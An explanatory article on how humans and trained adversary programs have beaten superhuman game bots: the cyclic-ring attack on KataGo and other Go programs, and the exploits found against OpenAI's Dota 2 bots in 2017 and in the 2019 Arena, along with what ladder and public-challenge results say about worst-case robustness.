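# Exploits in superhuman game bots, and what ladder records show about robustness

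## Game bots, ladders and what counts as an exploit

JBXKata005 is a program that plays the board game Go. It held the rank of 9 dan on KGS, a public Go server, and was the strongest bot there open to challengers when Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, played it fifteen times and won fourteen. Pelrine's research team published the results in *Human games*. He won with a single strategy, which he had learned by studying another program's games. *Game analysis*, the team's commentary on that program, describes it as a trap that a human would easily see and avoid.

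Bots for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II have lost in comparable ways after beating professionals or nearly everyone they played. These losses raise the question of how far a long run of wins shows that a program has no serious weakness. The answer depends partly on how the programs learn, and partly on who played against them and what those people were trying to do.

### How the bots learn and choose moves

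JBXKata005 runs a customised version of KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu created. KataGo learns by self-play, playing games against itself and adjusting its neural network to the results. For a given board position, the network's policy head gives each possible move a probability, and its value head estimates the chance of winning.

KataGo also searches before each move: it tries out continuations on an internal board and evaluates where they lead. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, set out the procedure. The search grows a tree of positions, adding one at a time. To decide where the tree should grow, the program walks down it from the current board, and at each of its own turns it follows the move with the highest value of

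average value + α × p × √(N − 1) / (1 + n).

The average value is the mean estimate over the positions already examined beyond the candidate move, and p is the probability the policy head assigns to that move. N is the number of positions examined from the present point onward, n is the number examined beyond the candidate move, and the constant α sets how much the search explores. Suppose N is 101 and two moves are still untried. Untried moves share the same provisional average value, so the second term decides between them. That term is 5α for a move with p = 0.5 and 0.01α for a move with p = 0.001, so the search probably won't examine the unlikely move for a long time. At the opponent's turns the signs reverse, but the probabilities still come from KataGo's own policy head, so the search models every opponent as another KataGo.

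In training, the policy head learns to imitate the outcome of this search and the value head learns to predict who won, so each round of games gives the next a better starting point. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on about 57 million games.

Go programmers measure search in visits, the number of positions the program examines before each move. By Wang and colleagues' estimate, that network plays about as well as a weak professional with no search, and is stronger than any human beyond roughly 128 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold at 64 visits for a later network. Both numbers are small, since KataGo can reportedly examine 26,000 variations in 20 seconds, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. Strength rises with the logarithm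 of the visits, so each doubling adds a similar amount. Ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

Some bots don't use search. OpenAI Five, which controlled all five heroes of a Dota 2 team, chose its actions directly from its neural networks. OpenAI (2018) trained it on 180 years' worth of games a day, 80% against its current self and 20% against past versions. Playing past versions was meant to prevent "strategy collapse", in which a bot drifts into a style that works only against its latest self.

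There is a decent argument, which Wang and colleagues accept, that self-play should remove easily discovered exploits on its own, because one side will eventually stumble on the winning strategy and the other will have to learn to counter it. Idealised forms of self-play even provably converge on a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. But a real training run is finite and mostly visits positions that the bot's own play leads to. OpenAI ran into this in March 2017, when its first Dota agent beat other bots but "got confused" against humans. The agent began to beat humans after the team randomised units' health, speed and starting level during training, which exposed it to situations it would otherwise rarely have met.

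### Ladders and other public tests

A ladder is a public ranking in which players meet many opponents and gain or lose rating after each game. The rating is estimated from the results, and people use it to predict who will win. The Go server KGS has such a ranking, and in 2022 three KataGo bots playing without search were 31st, 32nd and 35th on its list of top players, among some of the best players in Europe.

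Wang and colleagues, who used those placings to estimate KataGo's strength, also warned against relying on them. People concentrate less on a server than in a tournament, which makes the bot look stronger. Some of them probably cheat by consulting a program, which inflates the human ratings and makes the bot look weaker. People can also play the same bot repeatedly and adapt to it, while the bot stays the same. A determined ladder player can therefore act as an attacker, but the ladder gives players no special incentive to do so, because they can raise their rank just as well by beating other humans.

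An exhibition match consists of a few games against one chosen opponent, under conditions agreed in advance. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in such a match. He had a two-stone handicap, which means he placed two stones before KataGo's first move, a head start of about 18 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he had spent months studying the program and earned 50 million won for each game, plus another 50 million for each win.

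Casual games at the same handicap usually end differently. Nate Morse, a Go teacher interviewed after the match in Frank Lantz's *go lives*, said that the program FineArt gives two stones to any professional who challenges it online, at one minute per move, and wins about 90% of the time. Three games are too few to show how much of the difference came from preparation and prize money. Shin is also the best player in the world, the programs are different, and Morse thought that KataGo had played with some of its settings for handicap games turned down.

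FineArt's standing offer to professionals resembles an open challenge, in which a developer invites anyone to try to beat its bot. OpenAI held one for its Dota 2 bots. An open challenge brings in many people with different ideas, and if they talk to one another, they can all use what one of them discovers.

A developer hires attackers only to find a way of beating the bot, and they can keep playing the same version until they succeed. OpenAI describes something close to this from the development of its one-on-one Dota bot. A test player was beating the bot consistently, so the team increased the randomisation in training, and the player started to lose. The player had found a weakness that self-play left in place and might have found another with more time, so the later losses don't show that the bot had no weaknesses left.

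### Exploits, best responses and exploitability

Rock-paper-scissors is simple enough to show exactly what an attacker looks for. In this example, a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and one player picks rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each.

| Opponent's strategy | Player wins | Draws | Player loses | Player's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (a third each) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |
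| Always rock | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0 |
| Always paper | 30% | 30% | 40% | −0.1 |
| Always scissors | 40% | 30% | 30% | +0.1 |

Against an opponent who chooses rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, the player breaks even on average, so the preference for rock won't show in the score however many games they play. An opponent who always plays paper wins an average of 0.1 points a game from the player. This is the *best response*, the strategy that scores highest against the player's fixed strategy. Mixing in other moves can't improve on it, because a mixture's score is a weighted average of the scores for always playing rock, paper or scissors.

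*Exploitability* is the amount a best response gains beyond what perfect play by both sides would give:

exploitability = (best response's average score) − (average score under perfect play).

Perfect play in rock-paper-scissors gives each side an average score of 0, so this player's exploitability is 0.1. A player who always picks rock has an exploitability of 1, and one who picks each move at random with equal probability has an exploitability of 0.

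An *exploit* is a repeatable strategy that beats a particular bot through a specific error of that bot, rather than through better play in general. Constant paper is an exploit in this sense, but it is a bad strategy in general because anyone who notices it can play scissors and win every time. The program whose games Pelrine studied is also weak against other opponents. Tony Wang and colleagues trained it solely to beat KataGo, which makes it the *adversary* and KataGo the *victim*. It beat KataGo reliably but lost both its games against Wang, a novice at Go, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. In a month on KGS, it played over 2,300 games and settled around 17 kyu, a novice's rank.

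This pattern, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, is called *non-transitivity*. Wang and colleagues used it to distinguish an exploit from ordinary superiority. They would have hesitated to call their result an attack if they had found a more efficient way to train a better Go player. Shin's victory was not an exploit by this test. In the second game he followed a known opening sequence of more than 50 moves without error, which filled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. He had an 18-point head start, and although his approach required knowledge of his opponent, the moves would have been sound against anyone.

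Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions, but a winning adversary sets a lower bound on it. If the players alternate colours and a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, perfect play gives each side an average of 0.5, so an opponent that wins 97% of its games shows an exploitability of at least 0.47. A failed attack shows much less, because a better attacker might have succeeded.

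### Average-case and worst-case strength

A bot's average-case strength is its average result over the opponents it has met, and its worst-case strength is its result against whichever possible opponent does best against it. If the rock-favouring player is equally likely to meet any of a hundred opponents, of whom ninety-five choose moves uniformly at random and five always play paper, it loses 0.005 points a game on average. Its worst case is an opponent who always plays paper, against whom it loses 0.1 points a game, twenty times the average loss.

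*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) reports the average gain and worst loss of 43 programs, most of them entries in two programming competitions. Each match lasted 1,000 throws, long enough for a program to detect patterns in its opponent's play and respond. PhasenBott gained an average of 232 points per match against the whole field, but lost 112 to its most damaging opponent. Shofar gained an average of 152 and never lost more than 17. Which program is better depends on how likely it is to face the opponents that beat it most heavily.

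A bot's worst result against that field often understated how badly it could be beaten. When Lanctot and colleagues trained learning programs against each bot separately, the best of these programs took an average of 420 points from it, compared with 316 for the most damaging of the original 43 bots. A fixed population of opponents, however varied, can fail to exploit a weakness fully.

The two kinds of strength can also conflict. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses uniformly at random can't be exploited but gains nothing from opponents who always throw rock. Lantz makes the same point about poker, where perfect play wins less from a drunk tourist than play that targets the tourist's mistakes. Go, by contrast, counts only wins and losses, and Tseng and colleagues argue that it has no fundamental trade-off between playing well against ordinary opponents and withstanding hostile ones.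 If they are right, a Go program can be strong without being exploitable, and its weaknesses are simply errors.

### What "superhuman" and "amateur" mean in these cases

A Go bot is "superhuman" if the best human would almost always lose to it in an even game. Before his match against KataGo, Shin Jin-seo called a win without a handicap currently impossible, according to IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. Afterwards he said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently even with a two-stone handicap.

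"Superhuman" describes average-case strength. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 512 visits is more than 600 rating points above the top human, but they get this figure by chaining results between programs, which assumes that ratings are transitive. Their own adversary violates that assumption, though the figure is still a fair guide to ordinary games of Go. Tseng and colleagues call a program "human robust" if nobody can lure it into a game-losing blunder that a human would not make. A program can be superhuman without meeting that standard.

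The case for calling the Dota bots superhuman was weaker. OpenAI's one-on-one bot had beaten top professionals in 2017. In June 2018, OpenAI Five, playing under restricted rules, was beating amateur teams and had won two of its first three games against a semi-professional team at the 99th percentile of players.

"Amateur" covers an even wider range of skill. The attackers' home page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, calls the winning strategy simple enough for an amateur to replicate, but the amateur who did so against JBXKata005 is a 6 dan player, whom the Financial Times placed one level below the top amateur ranking. The team that OpenAI listed as amateur trained together and stood at the 93rd percentile, while the best team of OpenAI employees stood at the 46th. Tony Wang, the novice, beat the adversary but never KataGo. The weakest player said to have beaten a strong Go bot this way is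 a 5 kyu, a middling club standard. A contributor to the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* (2023) recalls that this player had reported a successful attempt on another server two months earlier. This second-hand account is much weaker evidence than Pelrine's fifteen recorded games.

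## The Dota 2 bots that the public was invited to beat

OpenAI twice let the public try to beat its Dota 2 bots, first a one-on-one bot in 2017 and then OpenAI Five in 2019. Each bot had just beaten some of the world's best players. In 2017, people found three repeatable ways to win, one of which took a lot of skill. In 2019, human teams won 42 of 7,257 games, and one team won ten of those.

### Lanes, creeps, towers and items

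*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the game from the developers' side. Two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one hero, and a team wins by destroying the Ancient, a building in the enemy base. Three paths called lanes connect the bases, with defensive towers along them. Each side also has a constant stream of creeps, small units that no player controls, which walk towards the enemy base and attack whatever they meet. Players collect gold from creeps and spend it on items that make their heroes stronger. A team can see only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings.

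In the one-on-one game, each player controls one hero and the two fight over one lane. A player wins by killing the opponent's hero twice or destroying the first tower in the lane.

### The one-on-one bot and the magic wand

OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists the one-on-one bot's results during the week of The International, the game's annual world championship. The ratings come from Dota's ladder, where 99.99% of players were rated below 7,500.

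| Date (August 2017) | Opponent | Rating | Bot's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Blitz, a former professional | 6,200 | 3–0 |
| 7 | Pajkatt | 8,500 | 2–1 |
| 7 | CC&C | 8,900 | 3–0 |
| 9 | Arteezy | 10,000 | 10–0 |
| 10 | Sumail | 8,300 | 6–0 |
| 11 | Dendi, a former world champion | 7,300 | 2–0 |

Sumail, the leading one-on-one player, called the bot unbeatable, then won two out of three games against the previous day's version. Nearly the same program had just beaten Arteezy ten times in a row, so a perfect score against one top player was a poor predictor of results against another.

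Pajkatt's win depended on buying a magic wand unusually early. A wand gains charges when a nearby enemy casts spells, and its owner can spend them to regain health. OpenAI had approved a few dozen item builds (sets of items to buy) for the bots to use, and none of them allowed for an early wand. The bot was generally very good at predicting who would win a fight, but it had trained through self-play against opponents who followed those builds, so it had never fought anyone with an early wand. Pajkatt baited it into attacking and then healed himself with the wand and some faerie fires, another healing item.

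OpenAI added his build to the approved list and continued training. By Thursday the bot was casting its main attack spell from where its opponent couldn't see it. Sumail pointed this out to the developers, who hadn't known that a wand gains no charge from a spell cast out of its owner's sight. The bot had apparently learned to play against wands, although OpenAI doesn't report whether anyone tried Pajkatt's plan on it again.

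Self-play also taught the bot to bait copies of itself into being too aggressive. On Wednesday of that week, the newest version kept losing a lot of health in the first wave of creeps, and the team considered going back to an older one before they understood why. More self-play eventually taught the copies to counter the baiting, but Arteezy was due that afternoon. The developers used Monday's bot for the first wave and the new one for the rest of the game, and finished joining them twenty minutes before he arrived. Arteezy lost all ten of his games to the combined bot.

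*Dota 2* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of 11 August, called the bot undefeated against "many top professionals" and named Sumail and Arteezy. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that Pajkatt had beaten the bot.

### Three ways to win in 2017

OpenAI also brought the bot to an event at The International, where visitors played over 1,000 games against it and could try to beat it by any means. The methods that worked were creep pulling, a rush with two cheap items, and an early kill with spells.

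In creep pulling, the player meets the bot's creeps as they appear between its second and third towers and makes them chase him instead of walking down the lane. He repeats this with each new wave until dozens of creeps are following him around the map. Meanwhile, his own creeps advance with little to stop them and wear down the bot's tower until it falls, so he never has to win a fight against the bot.

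Self-play was unlikely to find this exploit. The bot received rewards for winning and for simple measures such as its health and its last hits, the final blows that earn gold from creeps. A player who leads creeps around the map gives up last hits for several minutes before the tower falls. Berner and colleagues later wrote that when a reward depends on a long and specific series of actions, and any departure from it hurts the agent, the agent is less likely to explore that series thoroughly. A person who knows how towers and creeps work can plan the whole sequence before trying it.

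The item rush used Orb of Venom, which slows the enemies its owner hits, and Wind Lace, which makes its owner faster. Together they made the player much faster than the bot while both heroes were still at level 1, which usually led to an early kill. The player then had to use that lead to kill the bot again. This looks like the same problem that Pajkatt found, since the bot could hardly have learned to guard against a combination of items that it rarely or never faced.

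The third method used razes, spells that strike an area at a fixed distance from the hero. Several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000 killed the bot at level 1 by landing three to five razes in quick succession. OpenAI noted that this took a lot of skill, but did not say the same of creep pulling or the item rush. Landing that many razes is good play against any opponent, so the early kill is a doubtful example of an exploit, whereas creep pulling clearly targets a specific error by the bot.

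SirActionSlacks, a well-known Dota personality, tried to distract the bot by rushing it with couriers, the units that carry items to heroes, but this trick failed. OpenAI didn't publish how many of the 1,000 games the visitors won.

The developers thought they could fix all three weaknesses the way they had fixed the wand problem, but such fixes cover only weaknesses that someone has already found. For the five-on-five game, they wanted a system that could handle "totally weird and wacky situations" it had never seen.

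### How OpenAI prepared the five-hero bot

OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International in August 2018. In April 2019, after a total of about 45,000 years of self-play, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0.

During training, the developers randomised many things that had varied little for the one-on-one bot. A script still chose what each hero bought, but the team swapped, added and removed items at random so that the bot would face unfamiliar builds. This broadened the fix they had made after Pajkatt's win. They also varied which heroes took part. At one stage the five heroes tended to stay together in one lane and fight anyone who came, so the team assigned them to different lanes and penalised them for leaving those lanes. A later experiment suggested that this had made little difference.

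Berner and colleagues also explain how the training system chose which of its past versions the bot would play. Each past version had a score q, and the system picked it with a probability p proportional to e^q. If the current bot won, the past version's score fell by

0.01 / (N × p),

where N is the number of past versions in the pool. If the past version won, its score stayed the same. With 100 versions in the pool, one that the system picked 1% of the time would lose 0.01 after a defeat, and one that it picked 0.1% of the time would lose 0.1. The larger deduction makes up for how seldom the second version plays. Versions that always lost therefore dropped out of use, while those that could still win kept appearing. But every opponent in the pool was an earlier OpenAI Five, and none could teach the bot to answer a strategy that no version had played.

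### The OpenAI Five Arena

OpenAI (2019) announced the Arena after the match against OG and said the event would test "to what extent OpenAI Five is exploitable or can otherwise be reliably beaten". The developers knew that clever strategies would beat the earlier one-on-one bot, but said they didn't know how far this was true of OpenAI Five.

Other people were more confident. Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher, expected somebody to find a "cheese" strategy, players' slang for a trick that wins if the opponent doesn't know how to counter it. He also reported that N0tail, OG's captain, was sure his team would win at least one of five more games. N0tail thought the team would start winning more often after ten games and would win very reliably after fifty.

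The Arena ran from the evening of 18 April to midnight on 21 April 2019, a little over three days. Teams could choose from only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, because OpenAI Five hadn't learned the others to a professional standard. That allowed 6,188 possible teams of five, compared with about 168 million for the full set. According to Player.One (2019), players also couldn't ban heroes, which a normal competitive draft allows. OpenAI had removed illusion runes and several items, such as Manta Style and Necronomicon, that let a player control more than one unit.

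Everyone faced the same fixed program. In a Reddit Q&A that weekend, nadipity, one of the developers, relayed a colleague's explanation that the team had exported the model a few days earlier and that it wouldn't learn from the Arena games. Vice's *We Will Win* reported that the Swedish player Wagamama told other players, "The bots are locked. They are not learning, but we humans are." The players used Reddit and Discord to share what they found.

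### What the results were

The first human win came after 459 games, about six hours in, when Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, beat the bots in about 45 minutes with 34 kills to 24. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reported that three teams had won by the end of the first 1,000 games. By the end, 3,193 teams had played 7,257 competitive games, and OpenAI Five had won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%.

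In 3,140 of those wins, the human players left before the end. Jeffrey's *OpenAI's Dota 2 agents display their dominance over mere mortals* described them as admitting defeat. Berner and colleagues, who give the same number in a footnote, write more cautiously that people often abandoned losing games and that some left straight after an unfavourable hero selection, before play had begun. OpenAI Five never abandons a game, so OpenAI counted all of these as wins, although a small number of players probably left for technical or personal reasons. The bot won 4,075 of the 4,117 games that people played to the end (99.0%).

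Some players gave up after hero selection, and the way the bot chose heroes may explain why. In 2018 it estimated its chances for every possible pairing of teams, then picked whichever hero left it least vulnerable. Irpan calculated that 17 heroes allow about 9.8 million pairings, few enough for a computer to check them all. If the Arena version used the same method, as he assumed, many human teams must have started at a disadvantage.

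Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) attributes ten of the bots' 42 losses to one team, and says that only three other teams won three games in a row. Player.One gives the username of the ten-win team's leader as "ainodehna". These figures seem inconsistent with Berner and colleagues' count of 29 winning teams, since the four teams account for at least 19 wins and leave at most 23 for the other 25. Player.One's count of 22 winning teams does fit. Most likely, some people won with more than one line-up and OpenAI's later count treated each line-up as a team. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* mentions 115 winning players, enough for only 23 full teams.

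Those 115 players had an average rating of 6,500, when OpenAI placed a rating of 5,000 at about the 95th percentile. Most of them held the game's highest rank. Even the teams that beat the bots at least once won only 24% of their games. Some of the players may have been unpaid amateurs, but they were much better than most Dota players.

Pooling advice didn't visibly help the other teams. When Vice counted, the bot had 1,923 wins and nine losses, so human teams had won just under 0.5% of games, and nobody had yet beaten it twice in a row. After that, teams other than the one with ten wins still won between 0.4% and 0.5% of their games.

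### How the ten-win team played

According to ONE Esports, this team repeated a plan from game to game. Its players avoided team fights and split-pushed, attacking buildings in separate lanes instead of moving as a group. They also killed the bots' creeps before the creeps could reach the human base. Buildings in Dota are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so the bots couldn't do full damage even when they reached the base.

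The bots dealt badly with invisible enemies, so the players used invisibility to escape ambushes and to attack buildings and leave again. They also bought items that do extra damage to buildings. The bots were slow to return to defend their Ancient, so the human team could destroy it quickly once it was exposed.

This plan avoided team fights, where OpenAI Five was strongest. One of its developers said in the Reddit session that the bot had incredible coordination in them. Berner and colleagues note that early versions fell far behind when the enemy avoided fights, and that later versions learned to gather resources when they were losing. Avoiding fights was therefore not a new problem for the bot, and human teams had to exploit other weaknesses too. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, told Vice that the winners took advantage of "every single weakness" they could find.

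Some of those weaknesses came from OpenAI's scripts. A script decided when the bots bought wards, which reveal parts of the map, and the bots often dropped several in the same place, perhaps to make room for better items. The bots also couldn't see the areas that certain spells covered, because the developers hadn't given them that information. Brockman acknowledged that more training wouldn't fix the scripted parts, but he thought the bots could learn to handle invisibility.

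### Whether the Arena found an exploit

Ten wins with the same plan come close to the definition of an exploit, especially since they relied on errors the players could name. The case is less clear than creep pulling, because split-pushing is a normal tactic that also wins games between humans, and there is no record of a weak team succeeding with it. Before the event ended, Brockman asked whether people would find exploits that "allow even low-ranked teams to beat it", and the winners' ratings suggest that they didn't.

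He concluded afterwards that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits that human-programmed game bots suffer from", and said this gave OpenAI more confidence that it could make future systems robust and hard to subvert. The first claim fits the results, but the players had little time to practise. According to GamesBeat, people played against the bot for an average of two and a half hours, about three games of normal length. The most persistent played for nearly thirty hours, or around forty games, which is fewer than the fifty N0tail had thought a world-champion team would need to win reliably.

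Berner and colleagues drew a narrower conclusion in December 2019. They write that they held the Arena to find out whether "creative or out-of-distribution play" could consistently exploit the bot, since one victory over the world champions couldn't settle that. They then give the totals and discuss the bot's reaction times, without saying whether the ten-win team's results answered the question. In their conclusion, they claim that scaled-up reinforcement learning, or training by reward, can reach superhuman performance in competitive esports, and they don't mention the Arena.

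The same paper describes a bot that beat OpenAI Five far more often than any human team did. OpenAI trained this bot, called Rerun, from scratch in May and June 2019 with about a fifth of the computing power, and it won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. Rerun learned by self-play rather than by practising against OpenAI Five, so its wins probably reflect better play in general. OpenAI held no second Arena, and nobody knows whether split-pushing and invisible heroes would have beaten Rerun too.

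## The Go attack that an amateur learned from a machine

The Arena results leave some doubt about whether the ten-win team found an exploit or mostly played good Dota. The evidence for an exploit is much stronger in Go, where Kellin Pelrine beat several of the strongest programs by leading them into the same error in game after game. Other players have since done it too. The programs misjudge when a group of stones is safe, and explaining that error requires a few rules of Go.

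### Liberties, capture and living groups

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19×19 grid. Stones don't move, but a player can capture them. A stone's liberties are the empty intersections directly above, below, left and right of it. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and one in a corner has two. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties, so two touching stones in the middle have six between them. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, and all its stones come off the board together.

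A group is alive, meaning permanently safe from capture, if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes. To capture it, the opponent would have to fill both, but a stone placed in one eye would have no liberties as long as the other stayed open. A group is dead if it can't make two eyes, connect to a living group or capture the stones around it. Dead stones often stay on the board because neither player gains anything by using moves to capture or save them. When two enemy groups without two eyes hem each other in, they are in a capturing race, and the one that runs out of liberties first dies.

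*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) explains the scoring the research team used. A player gets a point for each of their stones on the board and each empty point in a region that only their stones border, and White gets a few extra points for moving second. Losing a group of 30 stones therefore changes the margin between the players by about 60 points, since one side loses 30 and the other gains 30.

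In the cyclic attack, the bot builds a group that closes into a ring around some of the attacker's stones, whereas most large groups branch like a tree. If those stones are alive, the ring can't use the space it encloses to make eyes. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. Unless the ring breaks out, makes two eyes elsewhere or captures some of the stones around it, it dies like any other group.

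### One game at 100,000 visits

Pelrine played White against a KataGo network that David Wu had trained for a tournament. According to *Human games*, this network should have been at least as strong as the one the adversary had learned to beat. KataGo used 100,000 visits per move, a strongly superhuman setting.

By move 36, Pelrine had a small group near the top right that KataGo, playing Black, could surround. By move 95, KataGo's stones had almost closed a ring around the group, and KataGo's best move was to fill the gap. By move 122, Pelrine had surrounded the ring from outside, though KataGo still had time to defend it. By move 210, KataGo could not save any of its stones in the top right, and it resigned.

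*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online explainer from 2023, explains how to carry out the later stages of the attack. The attacker's outer stones don't need to live, as long as they keep the ring from reaching the rest of the board. The attacker then starts filling the ring's liberties, even if a count suggests that the ring will win the capturing race. The bot often answers with small, slack moves elsewhere on the board. Some of its threats need a reply, but the attacker can ignore many of them.

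Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, another open-source program, at 100,000 visits, though some of his play would have been reckless against a careful opponent. At move 95, he tried to encircle Leela Zero's ring when he could have made a safer connection. At move 156, Leela Zero could still have saved the ring by capturing one of the groups around it, but it didn't, and it resigned at move 199.

### What Pelrine took from the adversary's games

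Pelrine learned the strategy from the adversary's game records. Wang and colleagues describe a typical game, with the adversary playing White against KataGo at 1,600 visits. The adversary opened so poorly that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90% before move 10, and a strong human in KataGo's position would also have had a large advantage. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small group in one quarter of the board that any player would ordinarily call dead. Elsewhere it stayed close to the edges, so KataGo took control of the centre.

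The team suspects that this made the later encirclement easier, because KataGo tends to leave moves unanswered in areas where it is already strong. At move 74, the adversary began using its "dead" stones to surround KataGo's group, which took more than 100 moves. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the group with a move that someone with a few months of Go experience might have found.

Pelrine copied the plan without the poor opening. He also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. In the one game he lost to JBXKata005, he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

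| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005 | Even games | Won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | Bot received 3, 5 and 9 handicap stones | Won at each handicap |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | Won 6 of 9 |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits | Won the published game |
| KataGo | 100,000 visits | Won the published game |

The research team doesn't say how many games he tried at 100,000 visits, so those two wins show that the attack can work at that level but not how often it does. Nine games at 4,096 visits are also too few to tell whether Leela Zero is harder to beat this way than JBXKata005.

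The nine-stone game is the most lopsided of these results. A professional with that head start would win almost every time against any opponent, human or machine. JBXKata005's handicap stones already surrounded the area where Pelrine wanted his inner group. He finished encircling the bot's stones by move 141, but left so many defects that the bot could easily have made its group live or captured key stones. It did neither, and resigned at move 227.

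Pelrine had no computer help during any of these games, but he is a very good player. The explainer compares his 6 dan amateur rank to that of an international master in chess. According to the explainer, most readers probably couldn't repeat what he did, although the method seems reliable for people with sound basic skills.

A reader commenting on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* objected that a computer had really found the winning strategy, using a lot of computation. The explainer's author replied that chess players also prepare with computers and still get credit for their wins. No one can memorise a winning reply to every possible move, so Pelrine had to learn a general plan and work out how to apply it in each new position.

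This also separates the cyclic attack from earlier ways of beating Go bots. Some people had found a game that a bot lost and replayed its key moves. Others used the Flying Dagger, an opening with complicated variations that bots misplayed, until Wu added a large collection of them to KataGo's training. The cyclic attack doesn't depend on an exact sequence, and it works against bots that search a great deal.

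### Other players and other programs

Other Go players soon reproduced the attack. Wang and colleagues list independent human successes against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. Tony Wang, writing for the team in the discussion of the explainer, also pointed to a user of the Chinese video site bilibili who seemed to have beaten several versions of KataGo while giving them nine stones. These successes are better evidence than Pelrine's own record of how easily people can learn the attack, because he had helped develop the adversary.

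The evidence about another program, Golaxy, was weaker at the time. A bilibili video showed it misjudging positions that contained rings. Wang cautioned that such tests don't prove anyone could steer a whole game into one of those positions. Tseng and colleagues later included Golaxy among the programs the attack works against.

The adversary itself did much worse against programs it hadn't trained on. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%), both at settings that Wang and his colleagues considered superhuman. It planned its moves as if it were playing KataGo, so its opponents' replies often differed from its predictions. Wang pointed out that someone who won 3.5% of games against the world's top human player would rank among the best 250 players in the world. A novice can beat the adversary, so even these few wins reveal a specific weakness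 in the two programs.

Wu thought this difference came mostly from training. The adversary had practised against KataGo for a long time but never against the other two. Different programs also prefer different moves, which could make a ring easier or harder to set up.

The flaw was already partly known, although the Financial Times called it previously unknown. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu writes that after people first noticed that bots misjudge rings, he tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thinks, a program called MiniGo in 2020 or 2021, and all of them shared the error. Pelrine's team didn't know this when it trained the adversary, and nobody had known that a player could produce such positions reliably enough to win with them.

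### What the bot gets wrong

KataGo's own estimates show the error most clearly. When KataGo loses to the adversary, it typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring.

Wang and colleagues measured the error over whole games with a standard penalty for predictions,

penalty = −ln(p),

where p is the probability that KataGo gave to the actual result. If KataGo gives itself a 99% chance and wins, the penalty is about 0.01. If it gives itself 99% and loses, the penalty is about 4.6. In games that the adversary won, KataGo's average penalty stayed unusually high until about 40 or 50 moves before the end, when it came close to the level seen in self-play. In some games its estimate also swung wildly back and forth before settling on a loss.

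The adversary's estimates changed more slowly and were less extreme. The comparison slightly favors the adversary because it had learned to predict games in which its opponent makes this error.

Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* described the method as surrounding the bot while distracting it elsewhere. Distraction may help a human attacker gain time, but it can't be the main reason the attack works, because KataGo evaluates the whole board at every turn. Its estimate stays high because it treats the ring as safe.

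Even when KataGo escaped, it may not have detected the threat. In all ten of the adversary's losses that Pelrine's team examined, KataGo had built a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but played elsewhere and let it escape. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement or connected the ring to another group. Most of its moves in those six games would have been normal for any player tidying up a won position.

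The games also end with large margins. *Adversarial policies in Go* shows ten games at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. It gives up most of the board to set the trap, so it has little left if the ring survives.

### Why rings might cause the error

Small rings of stones, such as those around a single-point eye, appear all the time in normal play and cause no trouble. Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. He says a notable case comes up only every few years in top professional play, and usually makes the Go news. A network that judged these large rings badly would therefore lose very few training games because of it.

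Self-play may also keep the error in place. Both sides use the same network, so if it rates a ring as safe, neither is likely to spend a hundred moves trying to capture one. The network then trains on few games in which a ring dies and has little evidence to correct its estimate. Tseng and colleagues similarly suggest that playing only against an identical opponent may discourage exploration and leave the network stuck with a poor way of judging groups.

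Rings are rare, which explains why KataGo had little chance to learn about them, but not why it judges them so badly. Wu attributes the bad judgement to how KataGo's convolutional network processes the board. In each layer, every point combines information from itself and its immediate neighbours, so information about a liberty on the far side of a large group has to pass from stone to stone through many layers.

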